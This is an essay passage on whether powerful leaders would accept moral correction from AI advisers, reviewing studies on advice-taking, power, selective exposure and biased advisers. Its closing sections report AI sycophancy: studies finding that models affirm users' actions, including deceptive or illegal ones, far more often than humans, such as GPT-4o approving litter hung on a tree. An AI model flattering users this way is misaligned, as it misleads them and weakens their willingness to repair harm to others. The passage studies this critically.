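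Finally, suppose that many tenants vote in marginal constituencies, so compensating them would win the missing votes for less money than a railway station would. The minister amends the bill to compensate them. She has still not heeded the moral advice, since she gave up nothing she wanted. We could tell whether the advice had influenced her only if the tenants had no political weight and compensating them meant building fewer flats.

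### Experiments on AI moral advice

Psychologists have tested whether people follow moral advice from a chatbot, but they have not tested ministers. An early experiment by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2023, used dilemmas such as whether to push one man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. It had 767 participants, and ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent from one trial to the next, according to *ChatGPT and the influence on moral judgement*, a summary from the German research institute bidt. Participants were more likely to accept the sacrifice after reading advice in favour of it, and it made no difference whether they believed a chatbot or a human had written the advice. Yet 80% said the advice had not influenced them, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*.

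Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (published as *Justification optional*), asked why people go along with such advice. In May 2023 they presented the bridge dilemma to 1,269 people in the United States, with a recommendation that either did or did not include an ethical argument. The recommendation was attributed either to ChatGPT or to a human moral adviser. Including an argument did not make participants more likely to accept the advice, whichever adviser it was attributed to.

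Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used problems more familiar than whether to push a man off a bridge. One was whether to break a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 when a stranger online would pay $300. Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the unselfish one. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o. Their answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice than after unselfish advice. Participants rated a human philosopher as more reliable than an AI, but advice attributed to him was no more persuasive.

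The second study comes closest to testing Shulman's idea, because it gave the adviser a good or bad record before it offered moral advice. The 490 participants answered a dilemma and then had three exchanges with a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave sensible answers to half of them and nonsense to the rest. For example, it told one person who asked about lazy teammates that daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant would help. AdviceAI then advised everyone on the original dilemma, and they answered it again.

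AdviceAI's record strongly affected what people thought of it. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had received sensible answers rated its advice at 38 on average, and those who had received nonsense rated it at −33. But the two groups followed its moral advice about equally. The published regression figures imply that selfish and unselfish advice pushed answers about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been sensible and about 29 points apart when it had been absurd, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a good record made people more willing to accept moral advice, the gap should have been larger when AdviceAI had been sensible.

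The direction of the advice mattered more. After sensible exchanges, unselfish advice moved people about 6 points towards the unselfish answer, while selfish advice moved them about 18 points towards the selfish one. This may be partly because most people already favoured the unselfish answer, which left less room to move further towards it. Even so, the figures are discouraging for anyone who hopes an AI would persuade leaders to make sacrifices.

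In a third study, with 663 participants, Landes and colleagues varied the reasons that AdviceAI gave for selling the laptop to the stranger. Good reasons worked no better than a recommendation followed by a restatement of the problem. Absurd reasons, such as that an underpriced laptop might feel unappreciated, pushed people about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer whenever a piece of advice "seems good enough". If leaders did the same, moral remarks could influence them even if the adviser had no long record of success. But they would only be taking the adviser's word, and a bad argument could reverse the effect.

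Wolff's dissertation, which reports four studies, also found that AI and human advisers had similar effects. Participants were more likely to revise a decision when they found the advice helpful, and persuasion depended partly on whether the advice fitted their own norms. The finding about helpfulness gives some support to the argument from usefulness, although it concerns the moral advice itself and not help with other tasks. The finding about norms suggests that leaders would tend to be least persuaded by the corrections they most need.

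People also say they distrust AI moral advisers, whether or not they follow the advice they get. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain saw advice from either humans or AIs on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Across the studies, participants trusted the AIs less. They also trusted both kinds of adviser less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it aimed at the best overall consequences even if someone was harmed. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than they would with a human. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett said that trust "isn't just about whether a system is accurate" and also depends on how comfortable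 people are with its kind of moral reasoning.

This matters for Shulman's argument because advice on pandemics and budgets often weighs overall costs against benefits. A leader who accepted this reasoning about vaccine purchases might dislike it when the AI applied it to her duties to her own citizens.

The participants in the studies by Landes and colleagues and by Myers and Everett, like Krügel's American subjects, were ordinary members of the public, not powerful actors. They judged imaginary cases and gave up nothing by changing their answers, so the experiments measured whether advice persuades people, not whether they act on it when they have something to lose. AdviceAI's record also lasted only a few minutes. A leader whose adviser had been right about three elections and a war might defer to it far more than these results suggest, but she would also have staff to argue the other side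 and public commitments that make it harder to change her position.

### What officials have asked chatbots

Some officials already use chatbots, and their questions give a little evidence about what leaders want from them. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens industri* that he often used them for a "second opinion". PC Gamer's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* quotes his examples: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" The second question invites disagreement, but nothing he said indicates that he wanted to know whether his aims were right. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, warned that relying on AI for simple things could lead to overconfidence in it. Shulman's argument depends on the same process.

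Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary until 2025, used ChatGPT for policy advice and asked it which podcasts he should appear on, according to Tech.eu. Policy advice can involve moral questions, but the only specific question Tech.eu describes is the one about podcasts, which is purely strategic.

An April 2026 freedom-of-information request showed that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking up their posts in September 2025. Both use AI privately, but the request did not cover what they ask it. Officials everywhere may also be putting moral questions to chatbots without saying so, and the reaction to Kristersson gives them good reason to keep quiet. Still, there is no public record of any of these four politicians asking a chatbot for moral advice.

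The British government expects its civil servants to use AI. One of its tools, Consult, helped analyse more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. A government spokesperson said that ministers focus on steering such work and "making the final decisions". Under this arrangement, AI advice reaches a minister only after officials have summarised it. If the housing minister's staff had asked about her bill instead of the minister herself, they would have passed on the names of the ten members but might well have cut the sentence about the tenants.

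## Are the people who gain power less open to moral correction?

The people in the experiments on AI moral advice were members of the public. Powerful actors might respond differently for two reasons. People who resist correction may be more likely to gain power, and having power may make people less open to correction.

Suppose transformative AI makes two people enormously rich. Ana spent twenty years fighting for control of an AI company, while Ben inherited farmland that turned out to be perfect for data centres. If people who seek power tend to be less open to correction to begin with, Ana is probably less open than most people, and Ben is about as open as anyone else. If power changes people, both become less open once they feel powerful. A society could guard against the first problem by choosing decision-makers by lot, but that wouldn't help much with the second, because the people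 chosen would start to change on taking office.

### Who rises

Intelligence, stamina and a good speaking voice help people gain power, but they don't obviously make anyone more willing to hear that their values are wrong. A clever leader can follow a complicated moral argument more easily, but can also think of more replies to it. Openness to correction depends more directly on how sure leaders are of their own judgement, whether they value advice, and how much they care about other people.

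The evidence on selection for these traits is mixed. De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017), in *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, cite earlier work which found that people are less keen to take a powerful position when they think of it as a responsibility. If so, the people who compete hardest for power will tend to see it as an opportunity, and De Wit and colleagues found that people who see power this way take less advice.

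People might also reject advice to look competent. *Individuals Adjust Their Degree of Advice Taking to Impress Others* tests, mostly in simulated job interviews, whether onlookers see people who follow advice as warmer and people who reject it as more competent. If they do, an organisation that promoted whoever looked most competent would favour people who reject advice, or at least people who have learned to reject it in public. A president who talks to an AI in private has no audience to impress, so this motive should matter less.

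A workplace survey gives some evidence on the other side. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) reports on 208 people who were about to start a graduate business degree, most of them still in full-time jobs. About four colleagues rated each person's openness to reconsidering decisions and how much the person considered co-workers' opinions. Colleagues who thought someone was a good leader also tended to say that the person took advice (a correlation of 0.57). Some of this is probably a halo effect, since people who like a colleague may give high marks for everything. But the result suggests that refusing advice isn't a reliable way to win followers.

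In the same survey, the business students reported how much say they had over pay, hiring and other decisions. The correlation between this kind of power and taking advice was −0.09, which is not statistically significant. The link became significant, though still small, after See and colleagues allowed for gender, how long the students and their coworkers had worked together, and whether the coworkers thought the student a good leader. Because the survey took place at one moment, it can't show whether managers stopped listening after their promotion or employers promoted people who never listened.

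Even a weak correlation between stubbornness and promotion can make a noticeable difference among the most powerful people, because they are so heavily selected. Suppose, for illustration, that stubbornness about advice has a correlation of 0.1 with whatever gets people promoted, and that both follow a bell curve. People in the top 1% for promotion would then be about 0.27 standard deviations more stubborn than average, and those in the top one in a million about 0.5. Roughly seven in ten of the second group would be more stubborn than the typical person, compared with half of the population. The other three in ten would still be easier to correct than most people.

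### Measuring how far people follow advice

To study change, researchers need to give some people a feeling of power at random and see what happens. The usual method is the judge-advisor task. A participant (the judge) estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate, and may then revise her own. Researchers calculate the weight she gives to the advice as follows:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

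Suppose a finance minister thinks a new railway will cost 20 billion. Her adviser says 30 billion, and she raises her estimate to 23 billion. Her weight of advice is (23 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 means she adopted his figure. If his estimate equals her original one, the weight is undefined because the bottom of the fraction is zero.

Two people who know about equally much should usually average their estimates, because their errors often lie on opposite sides of the truth. If the railway costs 26 billion, the minister's estimate of 20 billion was 6 billion too low and her adviser's estimate of 30 billion was 4 billion too high, but their average of 25 billion is only 1 billion too low. The normal benchmark is therefore a weight of 0.5 on the adviser's estimate. That is too low when the adviser is far better informed, so a leader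 with a superhuman AI forecaster should usually move most of the way towards its estimate.

People typically move less than halfway towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The adviser's apparent quality was the only sample or task characteristic tested that independently predicted how much weight people gave the advice.

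See and colleagues used this task in three further studies. In the first, 63 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities. Those who agreed more strongly with statements such as "I can get others to do what I want" gave less weight to another student's figures, which were the correct fees rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. As in the survey, the researchers did not manipulate how powerful participants felt, so other traits of people who feel powerful could also explain the result.

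The other two studies were true experiments. In one, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. The researchers then asked a random third of them to write for two minutes about a time when they had power over others, another third about a time when they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Those who remembered having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who remembered lacking it and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. Compared with writing about meals, only remembering power reliably changed the weight. The final experiment, with 126 undergraduates and real advice of varying quality, found weights of 0.19 and 0.25.

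The explanation seems to be confidence. In both experiments, participants who remembered having power gave first answers that were no more accurate, but they were surer of them, and surer people revised less. This probably made their final estimates somewhat less accurate. In the last experiment, those estimates were wrong by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group. See and colleagues report in their abstract that the high-power group was less accurate, which is a little too strong, since a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 9% of the time even if power made no difference.

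These effects are modest. The railway minister would move from 20 billion to 21.9 billion with the high-power weight from the coin experiment, and to 22.8 billion with the low-power weight. The illustrative figures for the four links gave an actor a 0.5 chance of being persuaded by a free adviser. If that figure described an ordinary person and power cut it by about a third, as in the coin experiment, it would fall to about 0.34, and the overall chance of acting on correction would fall from 0.06 to about 0.04.

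Still, writing for two minutes about a time one was in charge is a very weak imitation of ruling a country. Years of real power could have a much larger effect. A person could also learn from those years how often she is wrong, which she presumably wouldn't learn from remembering one episode.

### A more dramatic result, and its author

In *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (2012), Tost, Gino and Larrick reported far larger effects from nearly the same method. In their first experiment, 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs and earned a dollar for each guess within ten pounds. Students who had written about having power ignored the advice completely on 65.6% of their judgements, compared with 34.2% for students who had written about a trip to the supermarket.

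In Tost and colleagues' third experiment, 199 participants learned that their adviser had been either average or among the top 5% of performers in an earlier session. Low-power participants ignored the expert on only 6.7% of judgements and the average adviser on 31.0%. High-power participants ignored both more than half the time. The researchers argue that powerful people treat an expert as a rival and become more confident in response. In the fourth experiment, all 202 participants wrote about having power. Those who expected to cooperate later with an expert adviser ignored his advice on 15.1% of judgements, compared with 38.7% for those who expected to compete with him.

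If these results are right, better advice from an AI would do little to make powerful people listen. The last experiment would be more encouraging, since an AI isn't competing for anyone's job. But one of the paper's three authors was Francesca Gino, a Harvard Business School professor who studied dishonesty. The Harvard Crimson reports that an 18-month investigation by the school concluded that she had committed academic misconduct. The findings concern four papers, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Harvard revokes tenure of embattled dishonesty researcher*, and the paper on power is not one of them. Fortune (2023) reported that journals retracted one of her papers in 2021 and three more in 2023, the last three at Harvard's request.

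Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025. Gino has maintained her innocence and questioned the fairness of the process, according to Poets&Quants' *Harvard Strips Tenure From HBS Superstar Prof Francesca Gino* (2025). The bloggers at Data Colada, where the allegations first appeared, said they had reported the four studies for which they had the strongest evidence. They believe that many more of her papers contain fake data.

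The record of the power paper in Harvard's repository has no retraction notice. But Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's collaborators where the data in their joint papers came from, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments. That could mean only that a study ran on her survey account or that she managed the research assistants, and the project's organisers post the collaborators' answers without vetting them. Her reported involvement makes the experiments a poor basis for a strong conclusion, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong with them.

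The two papers are also hard to reconcile on the size of the effect.

| Experiment | Estimate | Weight of advice, low power | Weight of advice, high power |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues, third study | Coins in jars | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| See and colleagues, fourth study | University fees | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Tost and colleagues, second experiment | Coins in jars | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Tost and colleagues, using coins in jars and much the same writing exercise, found a gap more than five times as large as See and colleagues did. Tost and colleagues paid students for accurate guesses, while See and colleagues recruited adults through an online panel and paid them differently. This may partly explain why their results differ. It is still safer to rely on See and colleagues' finding that power makes people discount advice somewhat. It is unclear whether power also makes them treat experts like novices.

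### Responsibility and opportunity

Whether power makes people less open to advice seems to depend on how they see that power. De Wit and colleagues asked 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel whether they saw their power mainly as an opportunity or as a responsibility. The supervisors' subordinates then rated how readily the supervisors took advice. Overall, supervisors who felt more powerful did not take less advice. But among those who saw their power as an opportunity, the ones who felt more powerful did take less. Among those who saw it as a responsibility, feeling powerful made practically no difference.

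This result is encouraging but fragile, because it depends on an interaction between two traits among only 49 people, in an analysis with nine control variables. De Wit and colleagues also point out that selfish people might both see power as an opportunity and ignore advice, in which case their view of power would not be why they ignored it. They therefore ran an experiment with 217 managers and other powerful professionals in Chile and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the prices of a luxury holiday, a set of office furniture and an MBA. Some then wrote about a time when power had felt like a responsibility, others about a time when it had given them opportunities, and the rest about their last working day. Finally, they saw estimates attributed to experts, such as a travel company employee, and could revise their own.

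In these studies and a third, in which the researchers assigned people to a powerful role, those who thought of power as a responsibility took more advice. They were no less confident than the others, but they valued the advice more. So there may be two ways to get a powerful person to listen: lowering her confidence or giving her a reason to want help. The second seems more promising for AI advisers, since people who doubt themselves rarely become heads of government.

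In the same project, De Wit and colleagues also checked whether competent managers see power differently. Among 36 further supervisors, those who rated themselves as more skilled felt more powerful, but they were no more likely to see power as a responsibility or as an opportunity. The sample is small and the ratings are self-reported, but the result fits the view that ability is a poor predictor of openness to correction.

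How the experiment defined responsibility matters for people like Ana and Ben. The instructions mentioned having to meet expectations, making decisions with important consequences for others and answering for subordinates' work. An elected president faces all three. A billionaire who holds his fortune privately makes decisions with important consequences, but he may have no one whose expectations he must meet. A dictator has even less reason to think about expectations. If the feeling of responsibility comes mostly from having to answer to others, people who escaped accountability would also lose the feeling that kept them listening.

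Some forms of power may encourage people to ask for advice. *A two-factor scale of perceived power* distinguishes personal power, roughly the freedom to act without depending on others, from social power, which is control over other people. Among about 200 participants, those with more personal power were more likely to seek advice and those with more social power were less likely, though both effects were small. Someone who suddenly becomes rich gains personal power immediately, but gains social power only as he starts to use the money on other people. On this evidence, Ben might consult an AI more than he used to, at least at first. But he might also ask only his friends, or ignore the advice he gets.

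### From jars of coins to moral questions

In nearly all these tasks, participants give a number that can be checked. See and colleagues warn that factual judgements differ from attitudes. People accept factual advice mainly to be accurate, but they adopt other people's attitudes largely because of social pressure. An earlier experiment cited by See and colleagues found that on attitudes people are influenced more by others like themselves, and on facts more by people unlike themselves.

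Moral advice resembles both factual advice and information about other people's attitudes. Someone with de dicto moral motivation wants to get moral questions right, so she treats them rather like factual ones. The findings on confidence should apply to her fairly well: if power made her overconfident about the number of coins in a jar, it would probably also make her overconfident about the morality of a war. For people without that motivation, moral advice works more like other people's attitudes, and the estimation tasks are a weaker guide. Participants in the coin experiments who felt powerful held back from revising their estimates even though they gave up nothing by doing so, and a ruler told to return a province he has seized would have much more to lose.

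Power might also protect people from bad moral influence. See and colleagues describe research by Galinsky and others in which people who felt powerful were more willing to say what they really thought of a tedious task, even though others had praised it. A president with this independence could resist flatterers or a popular prejudice against a minority, but she could also resist her critics. Her independence helps only if her views were already better than those of the people around her, and power doesn't improve them.

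The estimation tasks could also miss one of the main ways power affects moral judgement. Earlier experiments that See and colleagues cite found that people who feel powerful are less likely to consider other people's points of view. In the coin study, participants who were good at taking another person's viewpoint gave no more weight to advice than the others did, which is unsurprising because estimating the value of a jar of coins doesn't require empathy. But a minister deciding whether to evict 4,000 tenants needs to imagine what eviction is like for them. If power weakens that ability, it could make her harder to correct on moral questions even if it didn't affect her confidence.

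Many moral decisions are also yes-or-no choices, so advice can lower a leader's confidence without changing what she does. Suppose a prime minister is 90% sure that closing a border to refugees is justified, her AI adviser puts the chance at 20%, and she will go ahead as long as she is more than half sure. Her confidence falls to about 77% with the high-power weight of 0.19, and to about 70% with the low-power weight of 0.28. Even if she weighted both views equally, she would still be 55% sure. In all three cases she closes the border. To change her mind, she would have to give the advice a weight above 0.57, which is more than people in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis gave on average even to advisers described as good. Unless a leader is already close to undecided, the ordinary habit of discounting advice is enough to keep her decision the same, and the extra stubbornness that comes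 with power would often make no difference.

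## Do people pick sources of advice that confirm what they think?

Leaders usually choose whom to ask for advice, so one who dislikes correction can avoid hearing it by picking advisers who already agree with her. Psychologists use the term "selective exposure" for the tendency to choose information that agrees with one's existing views. The idea became prominent in the 1950s, when Leon Festinger argued that people who have committed themselves to a belief or decision look for information that supports it and neglect the rest, because contradiction makes them uncomfortable.

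### What people choose to read

The best summary of this research is Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, which combines 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people stated an opinion or made a decision, such as whether to extend a store manager's contract. They then chose what to read from a list of article titles, half of which supported their position. In one early study, mothers said whether they thought heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then picked a speech to listen to. Most picked one that agreed with them.

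Hart and colleagues measure this preference as *d*, which is 0 when people choose both sides equally often and negative when they prefer the opposing side. The percentages below show roughly how often people would pick the side they agree with if they had to pick one. They come from reversing the paper's formula for turning choices into *d*.

| Condition | *d* | Share choosing the agreeable side |
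|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66% |
| Issue tied to people's values | 0.51 | 72% |
| Issue not tied to their values | 0.24 | 61% |
| Closed-minded people | 0.69 | 78% |
| Open-minded people | 0.11 | 55% |
| People confident of their view | 0.23 | 60% |
| People unsure of their view | 0.45 | 69% |
| Expert sources | 0.41 | 68% |
| Novice sources | 0.00 | 50% |
| Opposing information more useful for the task | −0.39 | 33% |

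On average the preference is moderate. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people are willing to seek out the other side close to one time in three. But moral questions are nearly always tied to people's values, so the 72% figure is a better guide to them than the average. Most participants were university students, and in the few groups that included other people, the preference was nearly twice as strong (0.66, against 0.35 for students).

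The result about expert sources helps to show whether leaders avoid moral advice because they dislike it or because they think it worthless. If people mainly avoided opposing views because they thought them worthless, they should become more willing to hear them as their quality improves. In these studies they became less willing, showing no preference when the articles came from novices and a clear preference for their own side when the articles came from experts. Hart and colleagues think this is because an argument against your view is threatening only if it is good. But the studies nearly always improved both sides' articles together, so perhaps people were attracted by a strong case for their own view rather than threatened by the case against it. Either way, a very capable AI could supply a strong case for whatever the leader already thinks.

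People who were sure of their views were more willing to read the other side, presumably because they expected to be able to refute it. See and colleagues found that feeling powerful makes people surer of their own judgement and less responsive to advice. If both findings carry over to leaders, power could make them more willing to hear an opposing argument but less likely to be persuaded by it.

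People preferred opposing information when it was more useful for what they had to do next, such as preparing for a debate. This reversal rests on only 11 of the 300 groups of participants. Hart and colleagues take it as evidence that people sometimes care more about being accurate than about feeling validated. That seems generous, since debaters study their opponents' arguments in order to beat them. The usual preference for information that agreed with them was about as strong when the issue could affect participants' own lives, as with smoking or a choice of career (0.39), as when it couldn't (0.35).

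So a leader might well ask her AI for the best case against her policy before a difficult interview. She would hear an unwelcome argument, but she would be looking for a reply to it. Kristersson may be doing the same when he asks chatbots whether Sweden should "think the complete opposite", or he may be asking with a more open mind.

Albarracín gave the news bureau a more hopeful example, in which a buyer who loves a house still has it inspected. The buyer wants to know the truth because they would have to pay to fix a leaking roof. A leader whose policy wrongs people without votes has much less reason to have the policy checked.

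### Chief executives and their friends

People who run large organisations are very different from students choosing articles in a laboratory. McDonald and Westphal (2003), in *Getting by with the Advice of Their Friends*, studied chief executives. In January 1999 they sent a questionnaire to the heads of 600 large companies and received 241 usable responses. The chief executives named the senior managers at other firms whom they had asked for advice on strategy in the past year, and said whether each was a friend or an acquaintance. On average they had sought such advice about nine times, about three-quarters of the time from friends.

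Chief executives whose companies were doing badly for their industry asked for advice about as often as other chief executives, but they went to friends more and to other people less. The shift was not large. According to the published coefficients, the chief executive of a company performing one standard deviation below average would consult friends about 11% more often and other people about 10% less often.

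Relying on friends for advice still seems to have affected companies. The more a chief executive did so, the less the company changed its strategy over the next two years, especially if it had been struggling. Three or four years later, struggling companies whose chief executives had turned to friends tended to be doing worse. To test whether advice from friends had caused the poor performance in the first place, McDonald and Westphal took account of whom each chief executive had consulted earlier. They also repeated the analysis on a later survey, with much the same result.

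They argue that failure makes executives doubt their own judgement, and that friends relieve the doubt by telling them they were right. But they measured only who gave the advice, not its content. Chief executives of struggling companies also consulted people in their own industry more. This fits a wish for reassurance better than a wish for secrecy, because executives who chose friends mainly to keep their troubles secret should have avoided others in their industry, some of whom work for competitors.

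Stricter oversight didn't obviously help. In the same data, chief executives whose boards were more independent of them, for instance because someone else chaired the board, relied more on friends. Perhaps people who feel watched want sympathy. This was a side result, and McDonald, Khanna and Westphal (2008) are more optimistic, arguing in *Getting Them To Think Outside The Circle* that a company's governance can influence whom its chief executive consults and so improve its performance. Advisers inside the company may have the same problem as friends outside it. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Confirming behaviour* (2020) describes a study in which the heads of poorly performing firms consulted internal advisers who were less likely to offer fresh insight.

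This counts against Shulman's argument that leaders will want accurate advice because it keeps them in power. Chief executives also have strong reasons to want accurate advice, since their pay and jobs depend on results. Yet when they most needed a second opinion, they tended to ask people who were likely to agree with them. They did this even though a falling share price is hard to ignore, and moral mistakes have no such clear signal. An AI might do better than friends if it is always available and free, but a worried executive could also use it to confirm what she already thinks, as she does with her friends.

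### Why an ally's objection can be worth more

People can have better reasons than a wish for flattery to pick like-minded advisers. In *The value of biased information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that someone who cares only about making the best decision should sometimes choose advisers who lean her way. His argument does not assume that allies are easier to consult or that biased advice is valuable in itself.

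The following example uses invented numbers. A leader thinks there is a 20% chance that her policy is wrong, and she would drop it only if that chance rose above 75%. She can ask either of two advisers. The candid one objects to 90% of wrong policies and 10% of right ones. The loyal one favours her, so he objects to only 30% of wrong policies and 1% of right ones.

Suppose that, of a thousand policies like hers, 200 are wrong and 800 are right. The candid adviser objects to 180 of the wrong ones and 80 of the right ones, so when he objects, the chance that the policy is wrong is 180 out of 260, or 0.69. This is below her threshold of 0.75, so she carries on with the policy. The loyal adviser objects to 60 of the wrong ones and 8 of the right ones, so when he objects, the chance is 60 out of 68, or 0.88, and she drops the policy.

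The candid adviser catches three times as many mistakes as the loyal one, but consulting him wastes the leader's time because he can never change her mind. She takes the loyal adviser's objections seriously because he rarely objects.

Her threshold of 0.75 means she thinks dropping a right policy is three times as bad as keeping a wrong one. Suppose she loses one point for each wrong policy she keeps and three for each right policy she drops. With the candid adviser, she keeps everything and loses 200 points per thousand policies. With the loyal adviser, she keeps 140 wrong policies and drops 8 right ones, so she loses 164 points. She is better off with the loyal adviser by her own standards, even if she has no desire to be flattered.

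Suppose instead that she thought the two mistakes equally bad, and would drop a policy once she was more than 50% sure it was wrong. She would then lose 100 points with the candid adviser (20 wrong policies kept and 80 right ones dropped) and 148 with the loyal one. The loyal adviser was more useful in the original case only because she was reluctant to change course. Which adviser is better in this example depends on how sure someone must be that a policy is wrong before dropping it. The candid adviser is better if that threshold is below 62.5%, and the loyal one is better if it is between 62.5% and 88%. Above 88%, neither adviser can influence the decision.

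Marissa Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where leaders often have to answer for their mistakes. She argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of bad consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. For example, a president has reason to worry about a war if a general who has supported every previous one opposes it.

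A leader who wants the truth can have reason to drop an ally. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser who shares her politics, a better-informed but more biased adviser, or both. If she starts with both and the informed adviser becomes more biased, she may exclude the ally, because this keeps the informed adviser truthful. If his bias grows further, she eventually replaces him. So it is hard to tell what a leader wants from advice by how closely her advisers agree with her.

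A better test is how a leader responds when an ally objects. One who keeps allies for Calvert's reason will sometimes change course, while one who wants flattery will more likely find a new ally. A leader learns nothing from a pure flatterer's approval, because he never objects.

Calvert's argument shows that preferring allies can be reasonable, but the preference can still do harm. In the example, the loyal adviser lets through 140 of the 200 wrong policies. The leader's threshold also reflects her values. If the policy would evict 4,000 tenants, perhaps she shouldn't consider abandoning it by mistake three times as bad as going ahead by mistake. Neither adviser tells her this, because both judge only whether the policy is wrong.

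The argument is also weaker for AI advisers, because the example assumes that an adviser can only object or stay silent. An AI could also say how strong its objection is. Suppose the candid adviser marked as serious only the objections that the loyal one would have raised, and marked the rest as mild. A serious objection would raise the chance that the policy is wrong to 0.88, as the loyal adviser's did. A mild one would raise it to 0.625 (120 wrong policies out of 192). The leader would then learn everything the loyal adviser could tell her and more, and she could ignore the mild objections.

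A leader might not trust an AI to grade its own objections. But if she did, and still passed over an honest AI that graded them reliably for one that objected less, Calvert's reason would no longer explain her choice. She might want to save time, or she might want comfort. We should therefore be able to learn more about powerful people's motives from their choice of AI advisers than from their choice of human advisers.

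### Advisers who learn to agree

Leaders can also end up surrounded by agreement without choosing it. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) explains how. Many firms have no objective measure of a worker's performance, so they base rewards on a supervisor's opinion. The supervisor compares the worker's report with her own impression, and a report far from that impression looks like poor work. A worker who can guess her impression therefore has a reason to move his report towards it.

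In the railway example, the finance minister averaged her own estimate of 20 billion with her adviser's honest 30 billion and came within 1 billion of the true cost. If he had known what she expected and reported 24 billion to look competent, the average would have been 22 billion, which is 4 billion too low. She would have believed she was combining two independent opinions, but because he had moved his estimate toward hers, she would have counted her own opinion more than once.

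In this theory, workers conform to their supervisor's views because the firm has to reward effort and relies on her to judge it, even though she doesn't want to be flattered. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can reward both effort and honesty. Such a contract may work for a company, but it is less likely to work for a dictator, whose officials may fear much worse than losing a bonus and have no court to enforce the contract.

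Training can push an AI model to agree with its user, much as a bonus can push an employee to agree with a supervisor. Developers often train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. *Who's in Charge?* explains that this can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The person rating the answers plays the role of Prendergast's supervisor, so a model can become a yes man even if nobody deliberately trained it to agree with its owner.

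### How sycophantic AI affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading AI models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when users described deception or illegal acts. If humans approved of 40 out of 100 actions, for example, the models would approve of about 60.

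In one of the cases, described by The Decoder, someone who couldn't find a bin in a park hung their rubbish on a tree and asked whether that was all right. The most popular answer on Reddit explained that visitors to parks without bins are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said it was fine, praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park. Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than most people's friends, so the models probably look somewhat worse in this comparison than they would next to a typical human adviser. GPT-4o is also no longer a leading model, and its successors could be better or worse.

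Cheng and colleagues also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, comparing a sycophantic AI with a non-sycophantic one. Even a single exchange with the sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict with someone else and to repair it. In the 2025 preprint, the researchers looked for a reason and found that the sycophantic AI's answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. This would be a serious fault in an adviser to the powerful, who may already be worse than most people at seeing other points of view.

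Participants also rated the sycophantic AI's answers as better, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. In the selective exposure studies, people chose between articles and could see from the titles which ones agreed with them. But the participants in these experiments did not choose the sycophantic AI, and they seem to have taken its agreement for good advice.

A leader who sincerely wanted the best moral adviser could still end up with one that flattered her. She might try several systems for a week and keep the one whose answers seemed wisest, which would probably be one that mostly agreed with her. She would need some test other than her own impression, such as giving each system cases in which she already knew she had been wrong, or describing a dispute without revealing which side she was on.

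These experiments measured what people intended to do, not what they did. The conflicts were personal, and the participants were members of the public. The researchers think that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable or technologically naive people, but they did not test politicians. Heads of state have more practice than most people at recognising flattery from humans, but it is an open question whether that practice helps with an AI, which is not seeking favours from them.

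### Moral verdicts in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* used privacy-preserving software to search 1.5 million real conversations on Claude.ai for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases of any one kind were rare, at fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were more common when people talked about relationships and lifestyle.

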